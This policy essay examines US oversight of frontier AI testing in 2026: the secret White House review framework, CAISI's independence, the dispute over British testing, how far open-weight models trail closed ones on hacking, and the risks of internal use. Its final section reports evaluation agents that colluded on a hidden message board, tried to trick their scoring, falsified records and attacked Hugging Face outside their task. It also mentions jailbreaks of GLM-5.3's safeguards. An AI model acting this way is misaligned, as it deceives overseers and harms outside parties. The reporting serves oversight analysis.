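The June order gave officials until 1 August to write a framework for reviewing new models. They met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies agreed to the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be.

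Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued in September to enforce a request for the records. The Office of Science and Technology Policy soon released 132 pages with almost everything of interest blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved. The two sides then reached an agreement, but the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

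Many critics complained that large companies had seen rules that their smaller rivals hadn't. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of their discussions. However, some smaller companies attended the August meeting, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

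Suppose a start-up with six months of cash is about to launch a model that is unusually good at hacking. A large rival that has read the framework can schedule its government review before its product is finished. The start-up learns of the review only when an official calls, and waiting 30 days uses up a sixth of its cash. Stan reports a similar complaint from the coalition, that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026).

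The complaint has less force for open-source developers if officials don't plan to review their models. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* relays anonymous accounts that officials told companies they would review only closed models. Still, a developer who wasn't at the meeting can't confirm the exemption or learn whether it will last. The exemption would also leave open models unreviewed, even though nobody can recall them after release.

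#### The NSA's two jobs

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The Treasury and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, also help build the benchmark, but the director alone makes the final decision on each model.

Suppose the benchmark contains 40 hacking tasks, and a software fault makes ten of them impossible. A model that could solve 36 if they all worked might solve only 27 and fall below a threshold of 30. An outside assessor might wonder why every model failed the same ten, but the office that built the tasks is more likely to assume they work.

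The NSA also benefits from a low threshold, because the government may see each model that reaches it up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. The agency defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and early access helps with both. The NSA may well apply the threshold honestly, but outsiders cannot check.

### What officials could publish safely

The administration hasn't fully explained the secrecy publicly, but there is a case for some of it. A benchmark built on the methods of foreign hackers could reveal what American intelligence knows about them. Developers who could see the tasks might train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then be a poor measure of what the models can do. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also adjust a model to score just below it.

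Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts part of this argument. Its 28 signatories range from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They concede that officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but they want its standards, requirements, structure and operational details released. Americans for Responsible Innovation elsewhere compares this with banking, where it says outside auditors have to understand how regulators define a violation.

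The framework isn't a single secret, and its parts carry different risks.

| Part of the framework | Danger in publishing it | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | Helps attackers and spoils the test | Keep secret |
| Exact passing score | Developers could aim just below it | Keep secret, but describe the level of danger in words |
| Types of model covered | Very little | Publish |
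| Who decides, and by when | Very little | Publish |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Little, if they describe kinds of work | Publish |
| Names of trusted partners | Gives thieves a list of targets | Publish the number in each industry |
| Result for a particular model | May expose an unrepaired flaw | Publish a summary after the repair |

OpenAI already describes its Critical threshold in words without publishing every test behind it, so there is a precedent for the second row. Officials would lose some flexibility by naming the decision-maker and the deadline, but doing so would pose little security risk. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling", and for these parts his criticism seems fair.

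### The American centre's independence

In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction. According to the article, the officials were increasingly worried that people would misuse advanced models for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing and sharing its findings inside the government.

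That concern would justify removing attack details from a report, but it doesn't explain a pause on all reports. Budd (2026), a Republican senator who supports the NSA's role, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He cited its reports on DeepSeek, which described security weaknesses in the company's models and helped American businesses avoid them. By November the framework had been ready for three months, and the centre still wasn't publishing.

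The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. ABC News reports that a director was hired and fired within days in April, and that the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, now runs both. In April, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios, according to Reuters.

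A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had made the move necessary. The confusion in June supports that explanation. Testers can do more good if their findings reach the president's advisers within an hour instead of waiting in another department. Some people also think the centre could get more funding by being closer to the president.

Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has done so. But the centre stopped publishing before the move, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

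The centre has always answered to a political appointee, so it has never been independent in the way a court is. It matters more whether its scientists can record a result that their superiors dislike. In the Fable 5 dispute, the centre said nothing publicly about the model's safeguards, so people had only Anthropic's account of the centre's view.

A shortage of staff makes this harder to fix. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, the centre's $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. With so few testers, officials have to choose which models to examine closely, and they have no published rule for that either. OpenAI's experts were probably useful during the GPT-5.6 tests, but a centre that can't finish its work without them is less free to disagree with the company.

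### The dispute over who tests first

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until American agencies had reviewed them. The request was more damaging than it first looked because the institute still publishes detailed results. Reuters reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) that officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. Stan (2026) quotes a blunter explanation in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*: "Because they're American companies".

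Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian report based on Politico and the Telegraph. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. British access may therefore have been unreliable even before the request became public.

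If a model can break into the software that runs American power stations, the US government has a good reason to want the first warning, but it can get that warning without keeping the British out. Suppose the American review takes 30 days and the British tests take 14. Run one after the other, they take 44 days, and a developer with a launch date will probably drop the second. If they run at the same time, both finish within 30 days, and each team can warn the other about what it finds.

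Another government's testers might also catch mistakes made by American testers, much as the British institute caught behaviour in Astra that OpenAI's own tests had missed.

The administration dropped its request in October. The Straits Times interpreted this as a softer stance on international safety work, which may be right. But an informal request had cut off the institute's access, and news of the reversal came through a newspaper. Neither event prevents officials from asking again before the next important model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the June order already envisages the US government getting a preview before any other partner.

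### Remedies

#### Published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, such as running a power grid or maintaining widely used software. A company that officials disliked could then point to its work and ask why it wasn't a trusted partner.

Criteria alone won't determine who gets access when places are limited. If 5,000 water companies qualify and a developer can support 100, officials could choose their friends without breaking the rules. They would also need a rule for choosing among qualified applicants, such as a lottery or priority for the companies that serve the most people.

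#### Independent assessors

The Federation's other proposal would bring in federally funded research centres to assess models, giving the NSA's work an outside check. The centres are independent of developers but less independent of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate the assessors. Cleared federal agencies would also keep the final decision.

The arrangement would still catch honest errors like the faulty tasks in the earlier example. It would be less reliable if senior defence officials wanted a particular answer. An Energy Department laboratory could recheck a sample of decisions each year, so that at least one assessor would be outside the NSA's chain of command.

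#### Appeal

An appeal requires a written decision, a reason for it, and a reviewer other than the official who made it. A reviewer with a security clearance could examine classified evidence and give the company a summary. The review must be fast, because a restriction may not last long. The GPT-5.6 preview ended after 13 days, so a reviewer who took a month would have ruled on a restriction that no longer existed. Three working days might be enough to decide whether officials had followed their own rules, even if the technical dispute took longer.

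The right should extend to organisations that officials leave off a list. OpenAI could complain directly to the White House, and Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick two days before the preview. A small security firm that lost a contract to one of the 20 chosen companies had no comparable access.

#### Allied testing

An agreement between the two governments could guarantee that British tests run alongside American ones, and require either side to give notice and a reason if it wants a delay. This is the only one of the four remedies that adds a check from outside the American government. It would not help the excluded security firm, because the British institute tests models and doesn't choose American companies' customers. The institute also answers to its own government, and it may hesitate to publish a result that could lose it access to the next model.

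Giving written reasons for decisions would be the best first step. It would take very few resources, reveal no test tasks and need no action from Congress. Without written reasons, a reviewer has no decision to examine, and nobody can tell whether officials are following their published criteria. To give reasons, officials would have to acknowledge that a request like the one to OpenAI is a decision, which the White House has so far refused to do.

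## What testing and access limits cannot reach

Written reasons and published criteria would make decisions about closed models fairer, but they have no effect on a model that anyone can download. They also come too late for a model that the developer's staff have been using for months, and they don't protect outsiders from a test that goes wrong.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them or limit who uses them. Restricting access to closed models therefore keeps hacking capabilities from criminals only as long as open models are worse at hacking.

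Open-weight models are worse at hacking than the leading closed models, but not by much. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI matched each open model with the earlier closed model it most resembled. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, but on simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

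The American centre's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) also matched the model's hacking ability with that of Opus 4.6, and its overall ability with that of GPT-5.2. Two months earlier, CAISI (2026) had placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier.

Z.ai then released GLM-5.3. Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete attacks without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of hacking tests.

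| Open model | Tester | Ability measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI and AISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Attacks on imitation networks | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues | Building complete attacks | About 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The best current estimate of the lag in hacking is four to seven months. In a joint report with the House's China committee in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that a safe six-month lag can no longer be assumed in cybersecurity. Its main evidence appears to be Anthropic's finding, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about a cheap open rival. Epoch AI's later figure is also close to the six-month lag that the committee rejects.

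How two models compare depends on the test. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Public questions can end up in training data, so private tests are probably the better guide. The science questions may also have become too easy to separate the models.

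The lag also depends on how reliable a model has to be. In July the two governments' institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 tasks about a browser component, while the best closed models averaged 20. But it completed The Last Ones, the imitation company network, in one of ten attempts, little more than three months after Mythos Preview first did so. The best closed models succeed six or seven times in ten. If an attacker could keep trying unnoticed, a model that succeeds 10% of the time would have a 90% chance of getting in within 22 attempts, though on a defended network the failed attempts might expose the attacker.

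### The dispute over distillation

Some of this progress may come from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, and that two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

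The dispute matters for access limits because nobody can distil a model they can't query. If distillation explains most of Chinese developers' progress, limiting Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations slowed them as well as criminals. If it explains little, the restriction did little to delay an open equivalent.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on attacks. This is plausible because American models refuse many requests for attack code, which leaves few examples for a model trained on their outputs. But Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only a month later, so whatever limited Moonshot did not stop Z.ai for long.

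### What a lag of some months is worth

Suppose restricting a closed model prevents $200 million of harm a month and costs legitimate users $50 million a month. After five months, attackers can download an equally good model, and the restriction prevents no further harm. If the developer lifts it then, the net gain is $750 million. If the developer keeps it for a full year, legitimate users lose another $350 million and the net gain falls to $400 million.

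The same year-long restriction would lose $200 million if the lag were only two months, and would break even at three. These figures exclude the benefit from flaws that defenders repair during their head start, which would add to the gain.

A developer can also restrict each new model, which would keep attackers permanently behind. The British institute estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, attackers whose models lag by four to seven months can complete tasks only about 36% to 55% as long as those the most advanced models can handle. That is a real handicap, but a hospital with unpatched software may be vulnerable to the weaker models too.

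OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If the recent pattern holds, an open model with similar hacking skills would appear between January and early April 2027. But the AISI comparison states that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jump that closed models made in April.

### The case for openness

A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so no patient record has to leave the building. The developer can't take the model away, as happened to users of Fable 5 when Anthropic had to withdraw it. Safety researchers can also study an open model's internals. Open models may be much cheaper too. AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, and the lower price is also available to attackers.

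Open models can help with defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

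*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which makes the best-known argument from marginal risk, found too little research to say how much open models add to existing dangers. That was a fair reading of the evidence then, but it's out of date for hacking. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

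The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that whoever breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker might have succeeded with other tools, so the case is stronger evidence that criminals use open models than that these models add to the risk of attacks.

The marginal-risk argument still works for abilities that are already widespread. The tenth open model that can find a simple flaw adds almost no risk, but the first one that can build a complete attack may add a great deal. The argument is therefore a good reason to leave most open models alone, but not to exempt the most capable one from testing.

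### Testing before the weights are public

Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 more cautiously than its earlier models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Selected partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

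The delay could do little about misuse after publication. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, people who download the weights get only the training, and the House committee says that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to remove the safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques, without retraining it.

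Two weeks is also a short head start for defenders, but at least the tests came before publication. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report from a Chinese-led international group, recommends dangerous-capability tests and preset thresholds before deployment wherever the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers keep the option of rolling a model back or shutting it down, which nobody can do once its weights are published.

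American and British officials can't require a Chinese company to wait for their tests before releasing a model, but they can still warn defenders quickly. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release. The joint Kimi K3 results came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. This was possible because Moonshot had offered a hosted version first.

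There is still a case for restricting closed models when open-weight models are available, but it lasts only months, until the open models catch up. Open weights also make testing before release more valuable, and they leave much of the decision about access to governments that may not share American or British priorities.

### Use inside the company

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March. A week later, its engineers start using the model without classifiers to write code on the company's own systems. Government testers get the model on 1 June, and the public gets it on 1 July. By the time the government tests it, the engineers have been using it for 12 weeks, and anyone who stole a copy in April has a version with few safeguards.

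According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that companies and regulators treat public release as the start of the danger, even though someone could steal a model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals before then. A company may also monitor its own staff's use less closely than its customers'.

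Testing can't prevent the theft of a model's weights, but an early test would help the developer decide how well to guard them. If the developer learns from the June test that the model can break into hardened systems, it will have protected the weights since March with whatever security seemed adequate for a weaker model. The developer can reduce the risk from its own employees with something like tiered access, in which most staff use a version with safeguards and the few who need the unrestricted version work under closer monitoring.

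Harmful action by the model itself needs a different kind of test, one that shows whether the model stays within its instructions when it has access to real company systems, and whether anyone would notice if it didn't. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes one such exercise, in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be a malicious Claude and looking for ways to start an unauthorised AI deployment there. OpenAI now says that the risk of unauthorised action applies to internal development as well as public use. It modelled its monitoring of Astra's public use on the monitoring it uses for its own staff's work.

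A rule requiring tests before internal use would need to define when internal use begins. Developers run a model thousands of times during training, and testing every saved copy would be impossible. A workable starting point might be the first time a model can change the company's code or reach its wider network. A few researchers could use the model in an isolated system while outside testers examined it, and other staff would get it afterwards. This staged release within the company would delay work less than keeping everyone out.

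The testing workload need not be overwhelming. If five developers each put ten substantially new models into internal use every year, and each model takes two weeks to test, two full-time teams could do the 100 weeks of work. Getting access to the models is harder, because an unreleased model reveals what a company will sell next year, which gives developers more reason to keep outsiders away from it than from a finished product.

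Some measures need less access. In a comment on the administration's AI Action Plan, METR suggested that the government prepare to require reports of large training runs, outside oversight of safety plans, and stronger security and internal controls above set capability thresholds. It also wanted someone to measure how far developers have automated their own research. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by having the government test models before developers use them internally.

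Models can pose risks while developers are using them internally, so the first test should happen earlier. A later test is still needed because developers often finish the safeguards for customers shortly before launch, and an early test can't establish how well those safeguards will work.

### When the test causes the harm

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

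The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Those that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks made impossible by mistakes in the benchmark. No person had told the agents to attack the company, and many took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

The evidence for this account is strong but incomplete. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than 1,000 full records of agents' work. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and METR says those agents are often unreliable. The data left out a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes otherwise.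 METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

As the incident shows, capability evaluations reveal the most when a model has good tools and no safeguards, which is also when it can do the most damage. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents began communicating on the evening of 8 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day, after a government review. Reviewing a public product's safeguards does little to protect against internal tests that run without them.

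Secure facilities help, but their designers have to assume that the agents will cooperate. One agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others joined within hours, so a weakness found by one agent was soon available to hundreds. Testers can limit this by running fewer agents at once and checking that no shared system lets them communicate. They also need monitoring that stops a run quickly. The agents communicated for more than two days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

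Testers should check that the tasks can be solved, and keep records where the agents can't reach them. METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. If nobody had noticed them, OpenAI could have misjudged how an agent had behaved.

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. METR also wants independent investigators to look for causes. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and to run experiments that remove parts of the data to see which ones affect the behaviour. Without such work, a developer may strengthen the test environment but leave the model just as likely to try to break out of the next one.

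The argument for testing still holds despite the attack, because an untested model with the same tendencies would still reach the developer's staff, and perhaps its customers. But any decision to run a test should take into account the damage it could do, which grows with the model's abilities. Only organisations that can contain the most realistic hacking tests should run them. A government centre with a few dozen staff should not run hundreds of unrestricted agents at once until outside experts have tried, and failed, to break out of its test environment.
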